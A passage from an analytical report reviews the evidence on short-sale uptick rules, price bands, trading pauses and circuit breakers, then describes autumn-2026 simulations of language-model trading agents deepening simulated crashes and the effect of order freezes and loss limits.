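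An uptick rule restricts only short sales. Every share traded has one seller, so these figures also indicate that short sellers did about a quarter of the selling in these companies. If they react to a falling price as strongly as other sellers do, even a complete ban on short sales would have a coverage of only about 0.25, which would stop a runaway only if κ were below about 1.3. The tick test restricted far less than a complete ban would. Weak results from uptick rules are therefore poor evidence against a rule that also covers ordinary sales.

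Without the test, prices moved slightly more over five-minute periods. Over a whole day, average volatility did not change, but small companies' shares became more volatile and large companies' shares less so. The economists also counted sudden moves that reversed within the next five minutes, which might be a sign of manipulation. For New York and American listings, large downward spikes occurred 338 times per 100,000 intervals in pilot shares and 281 times in control shares. For upward spikes, the figures were 339 and 281. If short sellers had been deliberately driving prices down, downward spikes should have increased more than upward ones.

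Diether and colleagues also found no effect on daily returns or daily volatility. For New York shares, bid-ask spreads widened slightly when the SEC lifted the test, and volatility within the day rose a little. The rise in volatility was clearest from one trade to the next and was absent when measured over 30-minute periods.

Diether and colleagues attributed much of this to the test's distortion of trading. Because short sellers could rarely accept a bid, their orders piled up as offers to sell, which narrowed the gap between bid and ask. Many trades then came from buyers accepting these offers, so standard measures overstated buyers' eagerness. When the SEC lifted the test, short sellers went back to accepting bids and trading became more balanced. They concluded that the SEC could safely abandon the test, which it did in July 2007.

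When the goal is to stop a runaway, however, making sellers wait is partly intended, because it keeps their orders from using up the existing bids. A calming effect that fades within half an hour matters little to an investor who trades once a month. It could matter more among agents that react every second, though the pilot did not test this.

### The dissent

The strongest critics of the repeal were researchers at the New England Complex Systems Institute. *Analysis Shows Uptick Rule Vital to Market Stability* (2008) reports their objection that the pilot took place in a fairly calm, rising market. Dion Harmon, one of the researchers, said the shares were "never put through the rigors of a volatile market". This is a serious weakness because a rule against runaway selling has little effect when prices are rising. The SEC's economists acknowledged another limitation, that would-be manipulators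 may have behaved well during the pilot because they expected extra scrutiny.

The institute's statistical case is less convincing. *Technical Report on SEC Uptick Repeal Pilot* (Harmon and Bar-Yam, 2008) reports that New York pilot shares returned 9.18 percent over six months, against 11.56 percent for control shares. The SEC's economists had judged this gap statistically insignificant. *Regulation of Short Selling* (Bar-Yam, Harmon and colleagues, 2010) calculates that the gap narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, with a probability of 2.7 percent against a cut-off of 2.5 percent. Combining the New York shares with those on Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, lowered the probability to 1.9 percent.

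They are right that such a small difference in probability should not decide the matter. But a researcher who tries several new tests after seeing the data is quite likely to find one whose result is statistically significant. One of the institute's other tests left out seven shares with unusually high returns.

Even if the gap was real, it does not show that the market became less stable. The pilot shares would also have had lower returns if the tick test had been keeping prices too high. In that case, prices would fall once, when the SEC lifted the test, and then grow at their usual rate. Harmon and Bar-Yam extrapolate the gap to a full year, which gives a loss of 4.8 percentage points, or more than two thirds of the average annual return. This extrapolation is valid only if the gap keeps widening.

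They also compared two periods of falling prices. In the year from March 2000, with the tick test in force, 14 New York shares lost more than 40 percent of their value in a single day, compared with 32 in the year from September 2007, after the repeal. From this and the pilot data they concluded that the repeal was "a major contributor to, if not the outright cause of" the financial crisis. But the later period included a collapse in mortgage lending that hit financial companies especially hard. The SEC noted in 2010 that volatility also rose in every major stock market, including those that still had price tests for short sales.

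### Rule 201

The crisis nevertheless persuaded the SEC to try again, and in February 2010 it adopted Rule 201. Once a share has fallen 10 percent, the rule keeps short sales above the best bid until the end of the next trading day. While in force, it is stricter than the tick test, which let a short seller accept a bid once the price had ticked up. But it is rarely in force. The SEC estimated that it would have applied to about 4 percent of shares on an average day between 2001 and 2009, and to 1.3 percent in the calm years from 2004 to 2006.

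The rule's stated aim was to let owners sell before short sellers, by allowing only owners to accept the best bid during the restriction. It does not reduce selling by the owners themselves.

Two days before the SEC's vote, Bar-Yam and colleagues argued that a 10 percent trigger would give up most of the tick test's protection. They calculated how a single large short sale would have affected the share price of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, given the orders waiting at one moment in July 2008. The tick test would have kept the sale from lowering the price, but a 10 percent trigger would have let the seller use up one bid after another until the price was down by 10 percent. The calculation correctly shows the protection the SEC gave up in order to leave most trading unrestricted.

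The first study of Rule 201 found no benefit. Jain, Jain and McInish (2010), in *Short-Selling*, report that the rule did not reduce short selling and that falling shares had recovered better without it. But their data end on 28 October 2010, before any exchange had to enforce the rule. It formally took effect on 10 May 2010, with an original compliance deadline of 10 November that the SEC later moved to 28 February 2011. Jain and colleagues say that many exchanges had adapted early, but since none was required to, their results are almost no evidence against the rule. A version published in 2012 added only two months of data from after the compliance date.

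Two of their other results are more useful because they do not depend on enforcement. Before the SEC approved Rule 201, short sellers' share of trading was 2.4 percentage points lower on days when a stock fell by 10 percent than on the day before. This is evidence against the idea that short sellers usually rush to sell during a large fall and deepen it. Jain and colleagues also simulated short-sale orders that obeyed the rule during the 2008 crisis. Up to 83 percent of them were filled within five minutes, so the rule would have delayed most of these sales rather than prevented them.

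### Comparing shares on either side of the threshold

A share that has just fallen 10 percent often recovers somewhat without any restriction, so its later rise is not evidence that a restriction worked. *Are Short-selling Restrictions Effective?* (Barardehi, Bird and colleagues, 2023; published in *Management Science* in 2025) therefore compares shares that fell slightly more than 10 percent with shares that fell slightly less. Both groups reached their low in the same 65-minute period of the same day, so the main difference between them should be the restriction.

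Short sellers traded 8 percent less in the restricted shares, though the data cover only off-exchange trades. Returns were 0.35 percentage points a day higher. Over the average restriction of 1.64 trading days, the gain totaled just under 0.6 percent, a real effect but small compared with a 10 percent fall. Volatility was also lower, and bid and ask prices were closer together. When the researchers repeated the comparison at false thresholds of 5, 6, 14 and 15 percent, they found no similar gain.

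Florindo, Penalva and Tapia's *Operate, not Amputate* used later data and paired each restricted share with an unrestricted one of similar size, price, trading volume and industry. Across 954 pairs, the restriction narrowed the gap between bid and ask by 7 percent and the price range within each minute by 13 percent, while trading volume fell by 4 percent. The rule mainly reduced short sales that accept a bid, which are the ones it targets.

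Neither team found signs of a magnet effect, as one would expect when a rule leaves owners free to sell. The result might not hold for a rule that also stopped owners from selling.

By contrast, Yue and Switzer (2019) found in *Effects of the short sale circuit breaker on the stock market* that Rule 201 did not reduce volatility or price falls within the day, and that it made the falls worse in the most volatile shares. However, prices reflected information better after large moves.

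### Why the results differ

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result under the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diether and colleagues | 2005 | Shares with and without the tick test | Slightly calmer within the day, no daily effect |
| Jain and colleagues | 2008 to October 2010 | Before and after Rule 201 formally took effect | No benefit |
| Yue and Switzer | No later than 2012 | The same shares on days of large falls before Rule 201 | No calming, worse falls in the most volatile shares |
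| Barardehi and colleagues | March 2011 to March 2013 | Shares just past and just short of a 10 percent fall | Calmer, with higher prices |
| Florindo and colleagues | 2016 and 2017 | Matched pairs on the same day | Calmer, with a larger rebound |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. According to Florindo and colleagues, Yue and Switzer compared restricted shares with the same shares on days of large falls before February 2011. But market conditions differed between the two periods. On 8 August 2011, for example, an unusually large number of shares triggered the rule. The two threshold studies largely avoid this problem by comparing shares on the same day, so they deserve more weight.

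Rule 201 starts only after a share has fallen 10 percent, so the share's return over the whole day mostly reflects what happened before the restriction, and any later benefit would be hard to see in it. The pilot had a similar problem because it averaged over all shares in a calm period, when most were not falling sharply. An effect that appears only during sharp falls could easily have disappeared in that average.

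The threshold studies are limited too, because they provide little evidence about the worst falls. Florindo and colleagues included restricted shares only if their lowest price that day was between 10 and 11 percent below the previous close. This makes the pairs comparable but excludes every share that fell past 11 percent after the rule took effect, including any runaway falls.

Barardehi and colleagues did not limit later falls in this way. In a robustness check that excluded the worst tenth of days for the market as a whole, their estimated gain rose from 35 to about 53 basis points a day. The rule may therefore have helped less on the market's worst days, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Yue and Switzer's result for the most volatile shares is consistent with this. Overall, Rule 201 probably steadies a typical share after a 10 percent fall, but there is no good evidence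 that it can stop a fall that is still accelerating.

### Whether prices settle too high

The main economic objection to uptick rules, made by the economist Edward Miller in 1977, is that they restrict pessimists but not optimists. Suppose half of all investors think a share is worth $90 and the other half think it is worth $110. If everyone can trade freely, the price might settle near $100. If pessimists who do not own the share cannot sell it short, they can only stay out of the market, and the price will be closer to $110. Not all theorists agree that such limits raise prices, and the SEC notes that in more general models they can make shares either too expensive or too cheap.

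Overpricing does harm beyond the losses of those who buy at the wrong price. In *The Uptick Rule and a Long View of Short Selling*, from the Tuck School of Business, Diether points out that short sellers help expose badly valued companies, such as the energy firm Enron. If restrictions delay that exposure, investors keep putting money into firms that do not deserve it.

The tick test seems to have had at most a small effect on prices. On the first day of the pilot, shares on the New York and American stock exchanges without the test underperformed those with it by 24 basis points, mainly because of the largest companies. The SEC's economists found no statistically significant gap on later days or over six months, and Diether and colleagues found no significant price effect even at the start. A small effect is plausible, because the test delayed short sellers but did not ban them, and owners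 who became pessimistic could always sell.

The gain of just under 0.6 percent under Rule 201 could have corrected prices that had fallen too far or pushed prices too high. If it pushed them too high, restricted shares should have lost the gain once short sellers could trade freely again. Barardehi and colleagues found no such reversal, and infer that the rule had blocked only temporary selling pressure.

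The estimates for the nine trading days after the restriction add up to a loss of about 0.1 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points either way if the days are independent. They show no reversal, but they are too imprecise to rule out that the whole gain disappeared. If the gap came from temporary pressure, it should also have closed as the unrestricted shares recovered.

Florindo and colleagues found more direct evidence that the rule delays the effect of bad news on prices. Of the worst tenth of overnight price changes after the trigger, 108 were in restricted shares and 82 in unrestricted ones. The difference is significant on a one-sided test but would narrowly miss the usual standard on a two-sided one. If it is real, the rule kept prices steadier during the day partly by postponing a justified fall until the next morning.

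The bias would probably be larger under a rule for AI agents that also banned ordinary sales, because pessimistic owners would also have to wait. Applying the rule in both directions, as Rule 80A did, would reduce the bias. The US uptick rules have never had a counterpart for purchases, and in Dercole and Radi's model this one-sidedness made bubbles larger. A two-way rule would still delay some justified price changes, but the delays would not always favour high prices.

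## Price bands, pauses and the rush to act first

Uptick rules leave owners free to sell at any price. A price band applies to everyone but, like the Hong Kong mechanism, restricts direction only at its edges. If the lower edge is $95, nobody can sell for less, but traders can still buy, and they can still sell at exactly $95 as long as there are buyers.

Many exchanges supplement their price bands with trading pauses. Most of the evidence on whether traders rush to act before a known threshold comes from these bands and pauses, and it matters for any rule that AI agents can anticipate.

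### How limit up-limit down works

On 6 May 2010, many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Moise and Flaherty (2017) report in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 pm. The exchanges then introduced a trading pause of at least five minutes for shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes, but a single mistaken trade could trigger it. In April 2013 they began to replace this pause with limit up-limit down (LULD), which reacts to bids and offers instead of trades.

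The LULD band is centred on a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The reference changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent. The band extends 5 percent either side of the reference for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10 percent for most smaller companies. When Moise and Flaherty studied the system, the band was twice as wide near the start and end of the trading day.

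Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100, so the band runs from $95 to $105. Heavy selling uses up every bid of $95 or more, which leaves a best bid of $94.90 and a lowest offer of $96.

1. The bid of $94.90 is outside the band, so nobody can sell to that bidder. Buyers can still accept the offer of $96. This is a straddle state, and it is the part of LULD that most resembles a direction-restricted rule.
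2. A seller lowers an offer to $95. The shares enter a limit state, in which trades can take place only at $95 and the reference price stays at $100.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes.
4. Otherwise, trading stops on every US market for five minutes and restarts with an auction. If the auction price is $91, that becomes the new reference, and the band runs from $86.45 to $95.55.

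LULD therefore slows some falls, but it doesn't set a floor, and a steady enough fall never triggers it. A share that lost 1 percent a minute would stay about 3 to 4 percent below its reference price and never reach a 5 percent band, yet it would lose 45 percent of its value in an hour. Mizuta and Yagi's simulated price limits failed in the same way when the limit moved faster than the price.

### What LULD changed

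Moise and Flaherty found that most limit states under LULD from May to August 2014 ended within seconds. Only 8.8 percent in the large-company group and 0.2 percent in the smaller-company group lasted the full 15 seconds. So a brief restriction at the edge of the band might often be enough, but nobody knows how many of these episodes would have ended just as fast without one. Straddle states were also usually very short, though more than 4,000 lasted over half an hour.

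LULD halved the number of pauses in the large-company group, from 0.44 a day under the earlier system to 0.21, but in the smaller-company group the number rose from 0.49 to 29.19 a day. After 87 percent of pauses in the large-company group, the price was back within 5 percent of its earlier level a minute after trading resumed, so most of these pauses were probably caused by a brief shortage of buyers or sellers, not by news. However, the 87 percent figure is based on only about 16 pauses.

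Many pauses in smaller companies came from a bad reference price. Suppose nobody trades a company's shares at the opening, when the best bid is $10 and the lowest offer is $30. LULD originally took the midpoint, $20, as the first reference. With the opening band of 20 percent, nobody could trade below $16, even if the shares had closed at $12 the day before. A 2016 amendment used the previous close instead. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then fell by more than 75 percent, with the largest drop in smaller companies and in the first half hour of trading.

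It is less clear whether LULD made prices steadier. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites an analysis by SEC economists in which LULD reduced extreme temporary volatility compared with the earlier pauses, but only under some methods. It also cites the exchanges' finding that fewer trades had to be cancelled, whereas Moise and Flaherty found no reduction. They disagree partly because the exchanges counted all of a share's cancellations in one day as a single event. LULD became permanent in April 2019, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*.

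### The morning of 24 August 2015

The largest early test of LULD came when a sell-off in Asia reached the US. According to the SEC's summary of the day, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2 percent down, was 7.8 percent down by 9:35, and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

LULD paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. These products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80 percent of all exchange-traded products had none. The ICI, the US fund industry's association, reports that some pauses began within a minute of trading opening or reopening.

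Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its basket of shares. On the morning of August 24th, 2015, many of those shares had not opened, so the basket was hard to value. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of waiting orders. A pause can give buyers time to return, but the basket remains hard to value until the underlying shares open.

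Late openings also distorted the trigger for a market-wide halt. The official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. At current prices, the basket held by the main S&P 500 fund had fallen 8 percent. A correctly measured index would probably have passed the 7 percent threshold, triggering a 15-minute halt of the whole market during a fall that reversed within ten minutes.

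### Whether a pause calms trading

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) studies 195 pauses on Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014. It compares them with 1,755 price moves of more than 5 percent in five minutes from before pauses existed, mostly in the same shares.

The pauses tended to break the trend. Traders placed more orders against the price move, and more than half of the orders placed during a pause were still open when it ended. Prices in these orders moved quickly towards a stable new level, so the pauses helped traders work out what a share was worth. But volatility after the pauses was about twice as high as in the comparison cases, and stayed high for around 30 minutes. The gap between bid and ask prices was about 20 percent wider for an hour.

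Some of that extra volatility may reflect larger shocks. Before 2013, a share had to move 10 percent to trigger a pause, while the comparison moves only had to exceed 5 percent.

A newer study, *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about volatility. It uses order records for 500 large companies and property funds on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. When orders would match at a price further from the last one than a set limit, the exchange delays the trade but keeps accepting orders. It widens the limit every three minutes until the price falls within it. On 13 March 2020, for example, orders for Toyota shares would have matched at 5,850 yen at 9:00. Trading began nine minutes later at 5,926 yen, because new orders had raised the price and the limit had widened.

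Tokyo sets its limits in yen, so the percentage move needed to trigger a pause varies from about 1.5 to 3 percent, depending on the share's price. Equally bad news about two companies can therefore pause trading in only one of them. Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to estimate that a pause reduces volatility over the next half hour by about 31 percent and narrows the gap between bid and ask prices by about 7.6 basis points. Simply comparing shares that paused with shares that didn't would have suggested that pauses increase volatility, because shares that pause are more volatile to begin with.

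The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has a pause rule with one that doesn't, so their estimate includes any change in how traders behave when they know a pause is possible. Kasahara and Yamada compare shares that are all subject to the rule, so their estimate leaves that change out. A pause could calm trading once it begins even if the rule made traders more nervous beforehand. Also, most Tokyo pauses occur at the morning opening, before anyone has had a chance to rush to trade.

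The Tokyo result is less encouraging for stopping a runaway than its average suggests, because it mainly describes shares that paused because their limit happened to be close, not shares whose prices were plunging. The benefit was also smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling.

### Why traders might hurry

The magnet effect is the main theoretical objection to bands and pauses. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, set out the argument Subrahmanyam made in 1994. His model has two periods and traders who need to trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as a fund that must pay departing clients. With no threshold, the fund sells half its shares in each period, because smaller orders move the price less. If the price is close to a threshold that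 would stop trading, the fund may be unable to sell in the second period, so it sells everything in the first. This moves the price more and makes a halt more likely. The UK government assessment *Stock market circuit breakers* adds that, in the model, traders may also move to a substitute market and make prices there more volatile.

In the model by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, traders rush because of the risk of holding shares through a pause. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) gives a different reason. Investors who might need cash later sell now to get ahead of others who might need it too, much as depositors do in a bank run.

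A halt can stop such a run or encourage one. Selling early is risky because, if nobody turns out to need cash, the early sellers have accepted a low price for nothing. A tight threshold limits how low that price can go, so early sellers have less to lose. Bongaerts and colleagues find that a tight threshold is best when a later shock is fairly likely, but encourages too much early selling when one is unlikely. A regulator would therefore have to know how likely a later shock is to choose the right threshold.

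### Evidence of a rush in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 share index moved 5 percent from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

| Date | 5 percent fall | Trading resumed | 7 percent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 pm | 1:27 pm | 1:33 pm |
| 7 January | 9:42 am | 9:57 am | 9:58 am |

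The regulators suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January, after the market had lost more than 10 percent in four trading days. After each 15-minute halt, the index was only about two percentage points from the threshold that would stop trading until the next day, so if fear of being unable to sell ever causes a rush, it should do so here.

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in second-by-second data on index futures under China's market-wide circuit breaker. As the index fell towards a threshold, sudden jumps became more likely, but further price falls did not, and ordinary volatility did not rise. Traders demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. In a comparison period without the breaker, the same distance from the previous close did not predict jumps. This fits a magnet effect, but both halts came within four days, so it is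 hard to rule out something else unusual about that week. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the breaker failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment.

Chinese shares also have daily price bands, normally 10 percent either side of the previous close, and *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes how some investors exploit them. For example, if good news justifies an 8 percent rise but few people know this, large investors buy until the price closes at the 10 percent limit. Other investors then assume that the price would have gone higher without the limit, so they pay more the next morning, when the large investors sell to them.

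The accounts at the Shenzhen exchange fit this description. According to the same team's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017), investors with more than 10 million yuan in shares bought on average 0.69 percent of a company's tradable shares on the day it hit the upper limit, and sold 0.51 percent the next day. Smaller investors did the opposite. Prices rose again the next morning and later fell back, by more when large investors had bought more.

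The strongest evidence comes from 119 struggling companies whose price limit the exchange cut from 10 to 5 percent. After the change, but not before, large investors bought at the 5 percent mark and sold the next day. Rises of more than 4 percent also became more common. The tighter band seems to have caused some of the large moves it was meant to prevent.

The large investors in this rush want the price to reach the upper limit, so fear has little to do with it. They don't have to plan together, because they can all tell which share to buy from a large rise in its price. They did not use a similar scheme at the lower limit, probably because it would require short selling, which is difficult and costly in China.

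### Evidence that traders hold back

Other studies found no rush. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two major European exchanges. As prices approached the threshold, traders became less aggressive, trading slowed and volatility declined. Falling prices began to recover before the interruption.

Kim, Liu and Yang (2013), in *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness*, found that China's price bands worked well. They compared the years from 1992 to 1996, when China had no daily limits, with a period when it did. With limits, volatility and trading returned to normal faster after a large move, and there was no magnet effect. Volatility also soon returned to normal when shares in struggling companies hit the top of their 5 percent band.

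That result and the Shenzhen evidence can both be true, because volatility may settle quickly after a share hits its limit even if the limit makes such days more common. The Shenzhen evidence seems stronger on whether limits attract traders, because it shows who bought and sold and compares the same companies a few months apart, whereas the Chinese market of the early 1990s differed from the later one in many other ways.

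The evidence on US market-wide halts is also divided. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found that trading and volatility in index futures rose as the market approached a threshold. But Markets Media's *Circuit breakers effective for managing volatility* reports research by the World Federation of Exchanges which found that traders tended to hold back just before the four halts of March 2020. The federation represents the exchanges that operate such halts, so it has an interest in the result. The studies also measured different things, since the first followed futures over seven years and the second followed shares around those four halts.

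### What separates the cases

| Safeguard | What traders lose when it takes effect | Behaviour near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| China's market-wide breaker, 2016 | All trading for 15 minutes, then for the rest of the day | More price jumps |
| US single-stock pauses, 2010 to 2014 | Trading in that share on every US market for five minutes or more | More trading and volatility |
| European interruptions | Trading on one exchange for a short time | Less trading and volatility |
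| Shenzhen daily limit | Trades above the limit until the next day | Large investors buy |

Secrecy does not explain the difference, because Clapham's sample included both public and hidden European thresholds, and traders slowed down in both cases. Hiding a threshold might still help where traders would otherwise rush, but we can't tell from this sample, because there was no rush to prevent.

The length of a halt explains some of the rush to act before it. The clearest rush out of the market came when the next halt would last for the rest of the day. But Hautsch and Horvath also found higher volatility in the half hour before US single-stock pauses, which lasted only about five minutes. They argue that the existence of a pause matters more than its length. Short pauses may also have a drawback of their own, since Moise and Flaherty cite a study of Nasdaq halts from 1997 and 1998 in which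 shorter halts led to higher volatility afterwards.

The best explanation is probably that US traders have more reason to fear being locked in. A US pause closes every market for the share at once, while in Europe other venues can continue trading when one exchange is interrupted. Clapham, Gomber and Panz (2017), in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, studied 2,337 such interruptions at Deutsche Börse, the German exchange, and concluded that venues did not need to coordinate them. A trader who knows they can sell elsewhere has less reason to sell early, even if few traders end up doing so. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two regions differ in other ways. It also doesn't explain Shenzhen, where the motive was profit.

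### Agents that can calculate the distance

An AI agent can calculate exactly how far a price is from a published threshold and update the figure with every trade. This ability alone is not enough to make agents rush more than people do, because a trader also needs a reason to act on the figure. High-frequency trading programs have been able to do the same calculation for years, and Clapham found no magnet effect even where they were most active. In an analysis by the UK's financial regulator, published by Markets Media, high-frequency firms as a group bought during sharp falls, while large investment banks sold heavily.

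High-frequency firms seldom hold many shares for long, so a pause rarely traps them with a large position. An agent that manages savings under a volatility target is more like the fund in Subrahmanyam's model, because it has sales it must make. If it can plan ahead, it may learn to make them before a restriction begins. Many such agents running on the same AI model could also choose the same moment to sell. If each expects the others to sell after a 4 percent fall, it does better by selling at 3 percent, so the rush can start well before the official threshold. The rush would start later if selling early by mistake were expensive.

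Profit-seeking agents could copy the large investors of Shenzhen without having to communicate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's planning agents already learned to drive a price up and sell to those who followed. A daily reset of the reference level makes this easier. If a share closes at its upper limit of $110, that price becomes the next day's reference, and buyers can immediately pay up to $121. A direction-restricted rule that kept the old reference of $100 would still forbid covered agents from buying the next morning, so anyone who had pushed the price up would have fewer buyers. But it would also hold back a justified rise for longer.

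Hui Chen tells Vereckey that regulators should not rely on price alone but also look for direct signs of disorderly trading, and that he saw no obvious ones as the US market approached its halts in March 2020. A trigger that also required such signs, for example a collapse in the number of waiting orders, would be harder for an agent to anticipate from the price. But agents could help set it off by withdrawing their own orders.

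Reducing the risk of being locked in may prevent a rush more reliably than making the threshold harder to predict. A rule could let covered agents sell limited amounts in regular auctions while the restriction lasted, so that agents that had not sold before it began would face a delay instead of a complete loss of access. The auctions would lower the rule's coverage by letting some amplifying sales through. That reduction is justified only if the agents would otherwise rush, and the evidence from human traders and simpler programs is not enough to show whether they would.

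## Restrictions tested on simulated AI agents

Two simulations from autumn 2026 applied restrictions to AI agents. One follows a single hour of trading second by second, and its agents copy decisions that language models made. The other follows five years of daily trading, and its agents manage savings by fixed rules. Neither tested a rule that restricts trading in only one direction, because the first froze the agents' purchases as well as their sales, and the second capped how much they could trade in either direction.

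### How three language models reacted to falling prices

For *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the researchers first asked three language models what they would do in 108 market situations. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini for short). In each situation the model held 300 shares, saw the recent prices, and could buy, sell or hold. The situations differed in four ways:

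- the price change over the last five minutes, from a 6 percent fall to a 6 percent rise
- whether the agent had just bought its shares or was already 3 percent down on them
- which of three companies the shares belonged to
- whether the agent had read an unconfirmed piece of bad news about the company

The researchers put each situation to each model three times, which made 324 answers per model.

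The models reacted to the bad news in much the same way. Luna sold in 77 percent of these cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the whole holding.

Without the news, the models differed widely. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold after large falls if it was already losing money, and did so in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent drop. Gemini bought after falls in up to 67 percent of cases if it had just acquired its shares, but sold in up to 33 percent of cases if it was losing money. DeepSeek's reaction to price therefore raises the loop gain, Luna's leaves it unchanged, and the effect of Gemini's depends on its position.

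### The one-hour market

The researchers then simulated a market in one stock with a constant true value of $100 a share. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate for each dollar it is above. Each share of net selling lowers the price by 0.04 cents in calm conditions, and by up to five times as much after a volatile minute.

Up to 800 agents trade in this market. Each manages 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, the time a published trading system took to reach a decision. Their cycles start at different moments. They buy and sell with the probabilities measured for their model, and they place each sale as a single order.

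One of three shocks arrives after ten minutes. The first is a false news item that reaches about 93 percent of the agents. The second is a sell program, in which an outside trader sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The third is the outside crash, a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes that resembles the US flash crash of 2010.

In the last two shocks, the price falls until value traders buy as fast as the outsider sells. The sell program sells 200 shares a second, so the price should settle about $2.50 below the true value. The outside crash involves sales of 733 shares a second, so the price should settle about $9.20 below the true value. In the simulation without agents, the price fell 2.6 percent in the sell program and 9.2 percent in the outside crash.

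Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. They sold about two thirds of their investors' shares at least 5 percent below the true value, and left those investors 6.9 percent worse off than if the agents had kept the shares. The same agents also caused a 6.7 percent fall during the sell program, which the market would otherwise have absorbed. Gemini's agents did less damage because some bought, and Luna's had no effect on either shock.

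After the false news, 400 agents running any one of the three models pushed the price down by about 9.6 percent. If DeepSeek's agents had spread the same sales evenly over four minutes, the price would have fallen by only about 5.8 percent. The rest of the fall probably comes from orders arriving in lumps of 300 shares, each of which moves the price further once the market is volatile. 200 DeepSeek agents caused a fall of 5 percent or more in 93 percent of runs, but never did when the researchers removed this effect of volatility.

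These results rest on only nine answers per model for each combination of price change, news and position. This matters little for DeepSeek, where the deepened outside crash mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent when the researchers resampled the answers. Gemini's results are much less certain. 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a fall of at least 5 percent in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the resampled answers.

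The researchers also let Luna decide live for each agent in the ten minutes after the false news, at prices its agents had already moved. Crashes were as frequent as with the measured probabilities, so using the probabilities as a shortcut seems sound, at least for this model and shock.

### Freezing orders and halting agents

The first safeguard is an order freeze. If the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute change, no agent may place a new order for ten minutes. A simple program applies the freeze without waiting for a language model, which would take four minutes to respond. Other traders continue as usual.

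The trigger is very sensitive. With the market's settings, three standard deviations is a fall of only about 16 cents, and one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. Two sales close together can therefore start a freeze, and the outside trader's sales start one within seconds.

The second safeguard is a loss limit. An agent that loses 3 percent of the value of a full holding must stop trading but keeps its shares. A related rule caps each holding at 300 shares. The third safeguard lets an agent act on news only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 agents.

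| Safeguard | False news, DeepSeek | Sell program, DeepSeek | Sell program, Gemini | Outside crash, DeepSeek | Outside crash, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Second source for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
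| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The freeze completely removed the agents' contribution to both price shocks. Loss limits did nearly as well, because DeepSeek's agents sell mainly when they are losing money, and the limit stops them before most have sold. Loss limits worked less well against false news, which makes agents sell before they have lost anything. Checking the news had no effect on the agents' part in the price shocks, because the agents were reacting to prices.

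This is strong evidence that a restriction can work if it covers every agent and starts early. But the test was easy in one respect, because the freeze lasted ten minutes, at least as long as either outside sale, and the true value never changed. By the time the agents could trade again, the price had largely recovered and they had little reason to sell. Testing a decline that outlasts the freeze would show what happens when agents who still have reason to sell are all allowed to sell again.

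The researchers tested how the agents responded to true bad news by lowering the share's value by 8 percent. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

So restricting agents need not keep a price too high, as long as enough other traders can correct it. In this simulation, the value traders knew the new value immediately. If agents were the first to understand the news, as may happen with a complicated company report, the same freeze would delay the correction.

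### Loss limits that sell

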